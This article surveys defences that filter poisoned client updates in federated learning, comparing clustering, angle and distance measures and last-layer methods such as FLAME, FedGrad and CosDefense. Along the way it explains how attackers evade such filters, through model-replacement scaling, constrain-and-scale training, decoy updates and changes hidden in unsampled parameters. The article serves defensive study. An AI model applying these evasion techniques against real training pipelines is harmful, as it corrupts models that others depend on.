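# Clustering and Spectral Anomaly Detection for Filtering Malicious Updates in Federated Learning

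## What the server sees in federated learning, and what it must filter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it was produced, such as on phones, in hospitals or on household devices. A central server sends the current model to a set of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own private data and returns the result, and the server averages the results. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging.

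The privacy of federated learning also makes it vulnerable. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the server cannot see the clients' data or training, which makes it easy for some clients to corrupt the shared model. One family of defences compares the vectors of numbers that clients send in each round. It groups the vectors by clustering or projects them into a few dimensions, then excludes outliers from the average.

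### One round of federated averaging

At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model $G_t$, a long list of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It picks $m$ clients at random and sends them $G_t$. Client $i$ makes one or more training passes over its $n_i$ examples and ends up with a local model $W_i$. The difference $W_i - G_t$ is the client's update. The server then computes

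$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\,(W_i - G_t), \qquad n = \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i .$$

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. Security papers often drop this weighting and give every client $1/m$. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defence that combines density clustering with clipping and noise, explains that the server cannot check $n_i$, so a malicious client could claim a huge dataset and amplify its own update. Clients can send either $W_i$ or the update without changing the average, since the server knows $G_t$ and can compute one from the other.

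In the image experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), 100 clients trained a network of 2.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten clients taking part in each round. The server in such a system receives ten vectors of 2.7 million numbers each round, with no information about how the clients produced them. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server sees only the combined result.

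Suppose ten clients with equal weights send updates for a single parameter. Nine honest clients send +0.1 and a malicious one sends −2.0. The mean is (0.9 − 2.0)/10 = −0.11, so the parameter moves slightly further than the honest updates alone would have moved it, and in the opposite direction. The attacker can set the mean to any value $x$ by sending $10x - 0.9$. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) state more generally in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that one compromised device is enough to manipulate a plain mean arbitrarily.

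A value of −2.0 is easy to spot among nine copies of 0.1. The attacker could instead send −0.1, which is no larger in magnitude than an honest value, but then the mean only drops to 0.08. The attacker has to weaken the attack to hide it, and much of the contest between filters and attackers is over how much weaker it has to be.

Instead of filtering updates, the server could replace the mean with a statistic that one value cannot move far, such as the median, which is 0.1 in the example. Fang and colleagues showed that such rules can also fail. Against Krum, which adopts the one local model closest to its neighbours, their crafted models raised the error rate on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) from 0.11 to 0.75. They also tested each local model on a validation set and discarded the harmful ones, which stopped only some of their attacks. This defence needs suitable data on the server,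 while a filter that only compares updates does not.

### The attacks

An untargeted attack aims to reduce the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack aims to cause particular errors without affecting other predictions. Attackers can use data poisoning, where they change the training examples and then train normally, or model poisoning, where they change the training procedure or the update itself.

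Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The client relabels its examples of one class as another and then trains as instructed, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had malicious clients relabel dogs as cats in CIFAR-10. With 40% of clients malicious, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell to zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, which someone monitoring that figure alone might attribute to a bad training run.

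In sign flipping, the client computes an honest update $\Delta$ but sends $-\Delta$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this the "Reverse Attack" in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. In an additive-noise attack, the client sends $\Delta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random vector. (*RobustFed* (2021) uses "noisy data" to mean noise added to the training examples, which affects the update only through training.) Li and colleagues consider such crude manipulations effective but conspicuous, because the resulting vectors inevitably lie far from the honest ones.

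A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in which the model gives the attacker's answer on chosen inputs and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels stamped on an image, or an ordinary feature of the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a classifier label green cars as birds. Training on such examples alone achieved little in their experiments, because averaging with honest clients' updates cancels most of the malicious contribution and later rounds remove the rest.

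Scaling up the update gets around this. Let $X$ be a model that already contains the backdoor. The attacker sends $m(X - G_t)$, and with equal weights the new global model is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big[m(X - G_t) + \sum_{\text{honest}} (W_i - G_t)\Big] = X + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{honest}} (W_i - G_t).$$

Late in training, the honest updates roughly cancel one another, so the last term is small and the server's new model is approximately $X$. This is why the attack is called model replacement. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the factor was 100 because their server divided by all 100 clients rather than the ten it had selected. One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a more careful variant for servers that limit the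 length of updates to $M$. If the boost factor is $\beta$, the attacker keeps the update shorter than $M/\beta$ during training, so that the boosted update stays within the limit.

Constrain-and-scale, also from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, generalises the idea to any detector the attacker knows. The malicious client trains on the combined loss $\lambda L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{ano}}$ and scales up the result. Here $L_{\text{class}}$ measures the model's error on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server, for instance by its distance from the global model.

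Sign flipping reverses an update's direction without changing its length, so a filter that measures only length misses it. Scaling multiplies the length but preserves the direction, so it gets past a filter that measures only angle. An update trained under the constraint may show little sign of attack in either measure.

### Honest clients that disagree

If every client held a random sample of the same data, honest updates would differ only by chance and an outlier would be suspicious. McMahan and colleagues call this the IID (independent and identically distributed) case, in which each client's training objective equals the overall objective in expectation. Real clients are non-IID. A phone holds its owner's messages and photos, which don't represent anyone else's, so its honest update may be far from the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this to argue against anomaly detection in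 general. They reasoned that federated learning exists to exploit unusual data, so the server should accept divergent models by design.

Experiments mostly simulate the disagreement by dividing up a standard dataset, in one of three ways.

Class shards are the oldest way to split a dataset unevenly among clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards. Most clients then had images of only two digits, and they called this split pathological.

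The most common method draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes making a separate draw for each class. With five clients, one draw might be (0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20, 0.03), so client 2 gets 52% of the images in that class and client 5 gets 3%. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the draws are. The probability density of shares $p_1, \dots, p_N$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha-1}$, so all divisions are equally likely at $\alpha = 1$, uneven ones are more likely below 1, and the shares approach equality as $\alpha$ grows. Published values run from 0.01 to 10,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, a fairly mild setting.

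In the third method, each client gets a fixed share of its data from one class. Nguyen and colleagues, testing FLAME on CIFAR-10, divided clients into ten groups, one for each class. They drew a set percentage of each client's images from its group's class and the rest at random, so 0% is IID and at 100% a client has images from only one class. *XFED* (2026) sends each example of class $l$ to group $l$ with probability $p$. The scales differ. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), the IID setting is 0.1, because an even spread across ten groups gives each group a tenth of every class. A FLAME setting of 50% would be about 0.55 on that scale, because a tenth of the random half also comes from the client's own class.

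All three mainly vary the mix of labels. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues warn that a fixed $\alpha$ leaves out the long tail of client sizes and clients joining and leaving, so results tend to look smoother than in deployment. They prefer natural splits where they exist, such as handwriting grouped by writer. The choice of split can decide how well a filter performs, so reporting that it was "tested on non-IID data" means little without the parameter.

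### Measures of detection and damage

For each round, TP is the number of malicious updates the filter rejects, and FN is the number it accepts. FP is the number of honest updates it rejects, and TN is the number it accepts.

| Measure | Definition | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection recall | TP / (TP + FN) | true positive rate, in standard usage |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | "TPR" in FLAME, by Nguyen and colleagues |
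| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | |
| Share of accepted updates that are honest | TN / (TN + FN) | "TNR" in FLAME |
| Backdoor accuracy | share of trigger inputs given the attacker's answer | attack success rate, in Sagar and colleagues |
| Main-task accuracy | share of ordinary inputs classified correctly | model accuracy |

FLAME's labels for its detection rates can badly mislead. In one experiment with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, Nguyen and colleagues report a TPR of 95.2% and a TNR of 100%. Under the standard definitions, this would mean that about two malicious clients got past the filter. Under the paper's own formulas, a TNR of 100% means that none did, and the TPR of 95.2% means that 40 of the 42 clients removed were malicious. The other two were honest, so recall was 100% and the false-positive rate was 3.3%. Tolpegin and colleagues use "recall" differently, for the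 share of a class of images that the model recognises rather than the share of malicious clients caught.

Precision also depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones. With 40 malicious clients in 100, it rejects 36 malicious updates and 6 honest ones, a precision of 86%. With 10 malicious clients in 100, the same filter rejects 9 of each, and precision drops to 50%.

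Detection figures also don't measure how much harm an attack did. A filter can miss several weak attackers whose backdoor is then diluted to nothing by averaging, or miss a single scaled update that compromises the model. Main-task accuracy has to be compared with the model's accuracy when there is no attack, which is only 22.7% for the word-prediction model in the FLAME experiments.

### The steps of a filter

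Whatever their mathematics, these filters share a sequence of four steps, which the ten-client example is enough to illustrate.

1. Represent. The server turns each update into the vector it will compare: the whole update, one layer of it, or a projection. In the example this is the single number.
2. Group or score. It sorts the vectors into clusters, or gives each one a number for how unusual it is. Nine values coincide at 0.1 and one lies at −2.0.
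3. Decide. It chooses what to reject. Nothing in the geometry marks −2.0 as the malicious value. The server rejects it because it assumes that honest clients are in the majority.
4. Aggregate. It averages what remains, here to 0.1, perhaps after shortening long updates or adding noise.

At the second step, "spectral" can refer to two procedures. A matrix's spectrum is its set of eigenvalues, and both procedures use the corresponding eigenvectors, but of different matrices. Spectral anomaly detection works directly on the updates. It finds the few directions along which they vary most, then looks for clients whose updates lie far out along those directions or are poorly reconstructed from them. Spectral clustering starts with a graph in which each client is a node and the links record how similar two clients are, then uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph to divide the clients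 into groups.

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a projection-based defence against label flipping. Their server subtracts the global model from each local model and keeps only the parameters that feed the output for the suspected class. It rescales these to zero mean and unit variance and projects them onto two principal components, the directions of greatest variation. In plots covering 190 rounds of training, honest and malicious updates form visibly separate groups, even when only 2% of clients are malicious. However, the honest clients in these runs all held IID data, and the published algorithm has no rule for deciding which group to reject without a person inspecting the plot.

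## Comparing whole updates by angle and by distance

The most direct way to compare two updates is to take them whole and measure the angle or the distance between them. Write $u_i = W_i - G_t$ for client $i$'s update. Its cosine distance and Euclidean distance from client $j$'s update are

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}, \qquad e_{ij} = \|u_i - u_j\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (u_{ik} - u_{jk})^2},$$

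where $u_i \cdot u_j$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|u_i\|$ is the length of $u_i$. Cosine distance is 0 for updates in the same direction, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite updates. If a client multiplies its update by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold, so none of its cosine distances change.

Suppose an honest client sends (3, 4), which has length 5, and compare three malicious updates with it.

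| Malicious update | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4), reversed | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| (30, 40), boosted tenfold | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| (3.3, 3.8), trained to look normal | 0.003 | 0.36 | 5.03 |

Euclidean distance exposes both the reversed update and the boosted one, but an attacker can reduce this distance by shrinking the reversed update. If the attacker sends (−0.3, −0.4), the Euclidean distance falls to 5.5, only slightly more than the 5 for a client that sends zeros, while the cosine distance stays at 2.

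In the FLAME paper, Nguyen and colleagues attribute large angles to malicious clients that poison much of their data or train on it for many passes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* that a single round can contain both long updates and updates at a large angle, and that no single measure would catch both kinds.

They therefore give each client a cosine similarity, the Euclidean length of its update and its Manhattan length, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For each measure, the server adds up the client's differences from all the others, then combines the three totals using their covariance so that measures that rise and fall together don't count twice. Against an attack that trains on rare inputs and keeps its update short, this held backdoor accuracy to 3.06%. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated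 Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) puts the two distances on a common scale more simply, by dividing every Euclidean distance by the largest in the round. That gives an attacker some control over the scale, because one very large update pushes all the other distances towards zero.

### Updates or whole models

The Euclidean distance between two clients is the same whether the server compares their updates or their whole local models, because the global model cancels in $W_i - W_j = u_i - u_j$. The angle between them can differ greatly. Suppose the global model is $G = (10, 0)$ and two clients have the updates (0, 1) and (0, −1). The updates point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2. The local models are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine distance is only $1 - 99/101$, or about 0.02, because both consist mostly of the shared $G$.

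Boosting also stops being invisible. A client that multiplies (0, 1) by ten moves its model from (10, 1) to (10, 10), a cosine distance of 0.23. Between models, then, the boosted update stands out about ten times as much as the reversed one, whereas between updates the boosted one doesn't stand out at all. When updates are short compared with $G$,

$$c(W_i, W_j) \approx \frac{\|(u_i - u_j)_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2},$$

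where $\perp$ marks the part at right angles to $G$. A filter that takes cosines of whole models is therefore close to one that uses squared Euclidean distance between updates.

The FLAME paper is ambiguous about whether to compare updates or whole models. Nguyen and colleagues write about angles between updates and rely on the fact that boosting doesn't change them. But their pseudocode computes cosine distances between the local models $W_i$, which boosting does change, so two implementations of the paper could filter differently. Huang and colleagues compute cosines from whole models and lengths from updates.

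Methods that group honest clients by the kind of data they hold also differ in whether they use angle, distance or both. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) compares updates by cosine similarity. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) compares whole models by both angle and distance, and notes that the two measures can disagree.

### Subtracting the mean update

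Adjusted cosine similarity brings length back into a comparison of angles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MUDGUARD*, a defence that trains a separate model for each cluster of clients, subtract the mean update $\bar u$ before taking the cosine:

$$a_{ij} = 1 - \frac{(u_i - \bar u)\cdot(u_j - \bar u)}{\|u_i - \bar u\|\,\|u_j - \bar u\|}.$$

Suppose two honest clients send the updates (2, 1) and (2, −1), and a malicious one sends (8, 0). The plain cosine distance between the honest updates is 0.4, but each is only 0.11 from the malicious update, which therefore looks more normal than either honest one. Subtracting the mean, (4, 0), from each update leaves (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (4, 0). The honest updates are still 0.4 apart, but each is now 1.89 from the malicious one.

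The attacker's updates also count toward the mean, so the attacker could shift it with a decoy. If one malicious client sends (800, 0) and another sends (−2, 0), the mean of all four updates is about (200, 0). From that mean, (−2, 0) lies in almost the same direction as the honest updates. The server would easily find the decoy, but it could miss the other malicious update unless it removed the decoy and recomputed the mean.

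In the encrypted version of MUDGUARD, clients send only the sign of each entry to save computation. This gives all updates the same magnitude, so the adjusted similarity has the same effect as the plain one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Similarities as distances and as features

A clustering algorithm can use the table of pairwise distances directly, taking $c_{ij}$ as the distance between clients $i$ and $j$. MUDGUARD instead treats each client's row of the table as a new vector, with one entry per client, and measures the Euclidean distance between rows. Two clients are then close if they have similar distances to the other clients.

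Wang and colleagues report the distances for a small backdoor experiment on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing) with six honest clients and four malicious ones. The first two columns of numbers below are for the first honest client.

| Measure | To the other honest clients | To the malicious clients | Between malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.88–1.01 | 1.16 | 0.0005–0.0015 |
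| Adjusted cosine distance | 0.86–0.95 | 1.54 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Distance between rows | 1.23–1.37 | 3.67 | 0.004–0.011 |

By plain cosine distance, the malicious clients are only 1.15 times as far away as the farthest honest one. Subtracting the mean raises that ratio to 1.6, and comparing rows raises it to 2.7. Much of the last gain comes from the attackers sending nearly identical updates, which makes a malicious row almost zero in the four columns for malicious clients. Those columns contribute about 9.4 of the squared distance of about 13.5 between an honest row and a malicious row. The gap would narrow if the attackers varied their updates.

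The honest clients' updates are also nearly at right angles to one another, so the malicious updates form the only tight group in the round, and a server that accepted the densest group would accept the attackers' updates.

In a larger test on MNIST, with 60 malicious clients out of 100, Wang and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 0.957 under a backdoor attack for rows of adjusted similarities, against 0.777 for FLAME, which uses cosine distance directly. The test favours their method because FLAME assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. It also changes two things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

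### What high dimension does

Two independent vectors of random noise are almost always nearly perpendicular when they have millions of entries. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero and typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries. For the network of 2.7 million parameters in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, that is about 0.0006, so two clients sending pure noise would almost certainly have a cosine distance between 0.99 and 1.01.

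Honest updates form a compact group only in some training set-ups, so a filter can't assume that they will. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that their directions were almost identical when clients ran federated averaging on IID data, and less similar on non-IID data. When clients sent a single gradient instead of training for longer, similarities varied widely even on IID data, and many were negative. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, used image and text tasks, and most of their datasets gave each client the writing of one person. They found that the average cosine similarity between honest updates fell close to zero within a few rounds.

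The difference in direction between honest and malicious updates may also disappear as training goes on. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that near convergence the average honest update shrinks to noise around zero. Honest updates and an attacker's random noise then each point against the average about half the time, so a rule that rejects updates pointing the wrong way can't separate them. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure when attackers sent Gaussian noise. Accuracy dropped abruptly near convergence with plain cosine similarity, but not with the adjusted version.

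Updates from honest clients with conflicting data may never become small. In a two-client experiment in *Clustered Federated Learning*, the average update went to zero while the individual updates stayed large and even grew, because they pointed in different directions.

Distances tend to become more similar as the dimension $d$ grows. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem by Beyer and colleagues showing that if the spread of vector lengths becomes negligible relative to their average as $d$ grows, the difference between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance, tends to zero. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plots the logarithm of this ratio for pairwise distances and shows that it falls as dimension rises.

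If every entry of each update is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance between two updates is about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$, give or take $\sigma$. With $d = 2.7$ million parameters, that is $2{,}324\sigma \pm \sigma$, a spread of 0.04%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distance is "meaningless" at this size and that Manhattan distance is better, because the gap between the farthest and nearest distances grows with $\sqrt d$ for Manhattan distance but stays constant for Euclidean distance. However, a typical Manhattan distance grows with $d$ and a typical Euclidean distance with $\sqrt d$, so both gaps shrink at the same rate, $1/\sqrt d$, relative to a typical distance. The method's good experimental results may come more from combining several measures than from using Manhattan distance.

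Bunching alone does not hide an attacker either. If honest distances varied by only 0.04%, a malicious update 1% too far away would be easy to spot. But real honest updates vary much more than that on non-IID data, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate obstacle to spotting malicious ones.

A small, concentrated change is harder to detect. Suppose an attacker shifts 100 of the 2.7 million parameters by $5\sigma$ each. The distance from an honest update rises from $2{,}323.8\sigma$ to $2{,}324.3\sigma$, which is within the normal variation between honest updates. Over those 100 parameters alone, the distance would rise from $14\sigma$ to $52\sigma$, which would be easy to detect, but the server doesn't know which parameters the attacker changed.

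### Sampling coordinates

Randomly sampling the vectors' entries shortens them with the least computation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* before passing updates to a neural network for anomaly detection. They call the sampled entries a surrogate vector, and they value the method's efficiency while conceding that it may not give the best representation.

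Sampling works well against attacks that alter every parameter. If a client reverses its whole update, any sample of entries is reversed too. But sampling is likely to miss changes concentrated in a few parameters. With 10,000 entries sampled from 2.7 million, the chance of including none of the attacker's 100 altered parameters is about 69%. If the server keeps the same sample every round and the attacker learns it, the attacker can leave those entries unaltered. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, object to sampling because it discards information and sophisticated attackers can hide in the dimensions it skips.

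They propose random projection, in which every entry of the short vector is a randomly weighted sum of entries from across the whole update. For $M$ clients, they show that

$$k \ge \frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\left(M + 2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ of its true value, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The size of the model doesn't appear in the bound. With 100 clients and $\delta = 0.01$, an error of 50% needs about 8,000 dimensions and an error of 10% about 200,000. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) derives a similar guarantee for cosine distance.

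Random projection preserves whole-update distances, so it also preserves their weaknesses. The attacker's 100 altered parameters changed the full distance by 0.02%, far less than the error that the projection can introduce.

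## Comparing selected layers, classes or transformed updates

An attack that alters only a few parameters hardly changes the distance between whole updates, but it can stand out when the server compares only those parameters. The server can work out in advance where to look for label flipping, because relabelling an image directly affects the weights for two classes in the network's last layer.

### Why label flipping shows up in the last layer

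The last layer of a classifier has one output per class. For class $c$ it computes $o_c = w_c \cdot a + b_c$, where $a$ is the vector of features that earlier layers extracted from the image, $w_c$ is the row of weights for that class, and $b_c$ is a constant, the bias. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, $p_c = e^{o_c} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for an image labelled $\ell$ is

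$$L = -\log p_\ell = -o_\ell + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $o_c$ is $p_c$. The term $-o_\ell$ contributes −1 if $c$ is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. If $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = p_c - y_c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,a.$$

Suppose an image shows a 5, and the model gives probability 0.7 to class 5 and 0.1 to class 3. An honest client has the factors 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for class 5 and +0.1 for class 3. A malicious client that relabels the image as a 3 has +0.7 for class 5 and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for class 3. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the honest client strengthens the row for 5 and weakens the row for 3, while the malicious client does the opposite. The two clients' gradients are 146 degrees apart over these two rows. They are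 identical for the other eight classes, because $y_c$ is 0 under either label.

The contrast grows as the model improves. As $p_5$ approaches 1, the honest factors shrink towards zero and the malicious ones approach +1 and −1.

A real update combines many images, most of which the attacker labels correctly. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, measured how much of the contrast remains in such an update. They had one client train a network of 11 million parameters on its CIFAR-10 images twice, once with the correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs.

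| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Rows for cat and dog | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Other rows of the last layer | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The last layer is such a small part of the full update that its 69-degree turn changes the update's overall direction by less than 0.02 degrees. However, the 0.41-degree angle may exaggerate how well the attack is hidden in a full update. A length of 351,000 is implausible for trained weights alone, so a few very large numbers probably dominate the update. These could be the normalisation layers' running statistics, which the labels barely affect. The angle might be larger if the server left them out.

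### Selecting the two classes under attack

Tolpegin and colleagues' projection method also uses rows of the last layer, but the server has to know which class is under attack or try them all. Jebreel and colleagues' server guesses the classes from the updates:

1. It divides each client's parameter changes by the learning rate to recover a gradient, and keeps only the last layer.
2. For each class, it adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients.
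3. It takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target of the flipping.
4. It clusters the clients on those two rows alone, using k-means, which sorts points around a preset number of centres, here two.

The server then rejects one cluster, using a score that combines size and tightness.

Jebreel and colleagues examined the effect of selection by plotting the same updates on two principal components, using first the whole update, then the last layer, then the two selected rows. With a 22,000-parameter network and IID MNIST data, honest and malicious clients formed separate groups in all three plots. With an 11-million-parameter network and IID CIFAR-10 data, the groups overlapped for whole updates but not for the last layer. When the CIFAR-10 data were non-IID (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 1$), only the two selected rows separated them clearly.

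Jebreel and colleagues plot the three representations but don't report detection rates for them under one clustering algorithm. A plot only shows whether a person could tell the groups apart. Even so, few studies isolate the representation this well, because most compare complete defences that also differ in how they cluster and reject updates.

They tested the complete defence with up to half the clients malicious, on digits (7 relabelled as 1), CIFAR-10 images (dog as cat) and film reviews (positive as negative). On IID CIFAR-10, they report that it excluded every attacker even when half the clients were malicious. They also measured how much accuracy on the attacked class fluctuated during training, by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With 40% of clients malicious on non-IID CIFAR-10, the result was 0.15 for their defence, 0.28 for plain averaging and 0.45 for Multi-Krum, which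 averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours. Without an attack, it was 0.14 for plain averaging.

Selecting two rows works best when all the attackers flip the same pair of classes. If attackers flipped different pairs, the changes would be spread across more rows, but the server would still examine only two. The film reviews had only two classes, so selecting the relevant ones discarded nothing. On that dataset, FoolsGold, an earlier defence that gives less weight to clients with similar last-layer gradients, did about as well.

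### Adding up the gradient for each class

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compresses the last layer much further. The server sums each row of the weight gradient, which gives one number per class, and collects the bias gradients in a second vector of the same length. A ten-class model therefore yields 20 numbers per client. For each of the two vectors, the server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients and averages it over the rounds in which both took part. It then runs k-means with two clusters on the clients' lists of similarities, much as MUDGUARD clusters the rows of a similarity table.

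The reasoning is that backdoor attackers train on the same kind of poisoned data, so their class sums resemble one another, while the sums of honest clients with non-IID data vary. But an attacker can change a row without changing its sum, for example by raising one weight by 0.5 and lowering another by 0.5.

FedGrad's second filter compares each client's last layer with the average. It gives a high score to clients whose last layer moves less than average in the average direction. The server removes clients flagged by either filter, unless they have built up enough trust in earlier rounds.

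In the FedGrad experiments on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the clients were malicious and relabelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. This is an edge-case backdoor, one that uses inputs so rare that honest clients seldom have examples to correct it. Half of each class's images went to one group of clients and the rest were spread at random. Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of the defence separately:

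| Filter | Detection recall | False-positive rate | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering on class sums | 0.68 | 0.35 | 76.0% |
| Comparison with the average | 0.95 | 0.36 | 48.2% |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.43 | 3.0% |
| Both, with trust scores | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.5% |

Used alone, the class sums missed about a third of the malicious updates and barely weakened the backdoor. Even with the filter that caught 95% of the malicious updates, the backdoor still worked on almost half the test images.

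The false-positive rate of the comparison with the average results largely from its threshold, which is never higher than the median score. The method therefore flags about half the clients, however many are malicious. If a quarter of clients are malicious and the flagged half includes 95% of them, it must also include about 35% of the honest clients, close to the 36% in the table.

In the main test of the same attack, which ran for 1,000 rounds, FedGrad held backdoor accuracy to 5.1% with no loss of main-task accuracy, while backdoor accuracy reached 71.4% under both plain averaging and FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues describe FedGrad's detection as almost 100% correct. This is true of its recall, but in the ablation test the complete filter also rejected three in ten honest updates.

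### Comparing the last layer with the global model

CosDefense avoids comparing clients with one another. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, have the server take the last layer $G_L$ of the global model and the last layer $u_{i,L}$ of each update, and compute

$$s_i = \left|\frac{G_L \cdot u_{i,L}}{\|G_L\|\,\|u_{i,L}\|}\right|.$$

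The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and rejects every client whose score is above the mean. The rescaling doesn't affect which clients the server rejects, because it shifts the mean along with the scores. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one is above the mean, so the server rejects at least one client even in rounds without an attack.

Yaldiz and colleagues chose the last layer after training ten models separately on non-IID MNIST data. Layers near the input were similar across clients, and the last layer differed most because the clients held different mixtures of labels. This is evidence that the last layer reflects a client's labels, but all ten clients were honest, so the layer that best reveals relabelled data also differs most among honest clients.

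The paper presents CosDefense as a backdoor defence, but its experiments use an untargeted attack, inner-product manipulation. Malicious clients craft their updates so that the average points against the true gradient. The attack began at round 200 of 1,000, with 30% of clients malicious and ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. Half of each class's images went to a tenth of the clients. Yaldiz and colleagues report these final accuracies:

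| Dataset | No defence | Krum | Clipping and median | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

The CosDefense paper attributes the difference in results to its use of the last layer, since Krum and the median use all the layers. However, CosDefense also uses a different measure and a different rule for rejecting clients, so the comparison can't show which of these three differences mattered.

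Taking the absolute value gives an update and its exact reverse the same score, so a client that reverses its honest update is no more likely to be rejected than if it had sent the original. The client can also scale up the reversed update without changing its score.

### Running the models and comparing their outputs

The server can run each client's model on the same artificial inputs and compare the results instead of the parameters. Because the inputs are artificial, the server needs no data of its own.

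*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) looks for signs of how each client trained, to avoid rejecting honest clients merely because their data is unusual. The server examines the structure of the last layer's weights and compares the outputs of the local models. In the experiments for *Venomancer* (2024), a backdoor attack with hard-to-see triggers, the server ran DeepSight on 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds, so it ran every client's model 60,000 times. Random inputs are unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoor that stays inactive without it may barely affect the outputs. To limit the damage from poisoned models that escape the filter, *DeepSight* relies on weight clipping.

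The FedGrad paper cites a backdoor accuracy of 7.1% and a main-task accuracy of 80.5% for DeepSight against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10. Both look slightly worse than FedGrad's 5.1% and 84.6%, but the gap may come from differences in set-up, because Nguyen and colleagues had no public code for DeepSight and couldn't reproduce its result.

*XMAM* (Zhang, Hei and colleagues, 2022) compares updates by their outputs on a single input, a matrix of ones. The server loads each update, rather than the local model, into the network as if it were a full set of parameters. It feeds in the matrix and records the softmax probabilities, ten numbers for a ten-class task. It then groups these vectors with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters without a preset number of clusters, and keeps the updates in the largest one.

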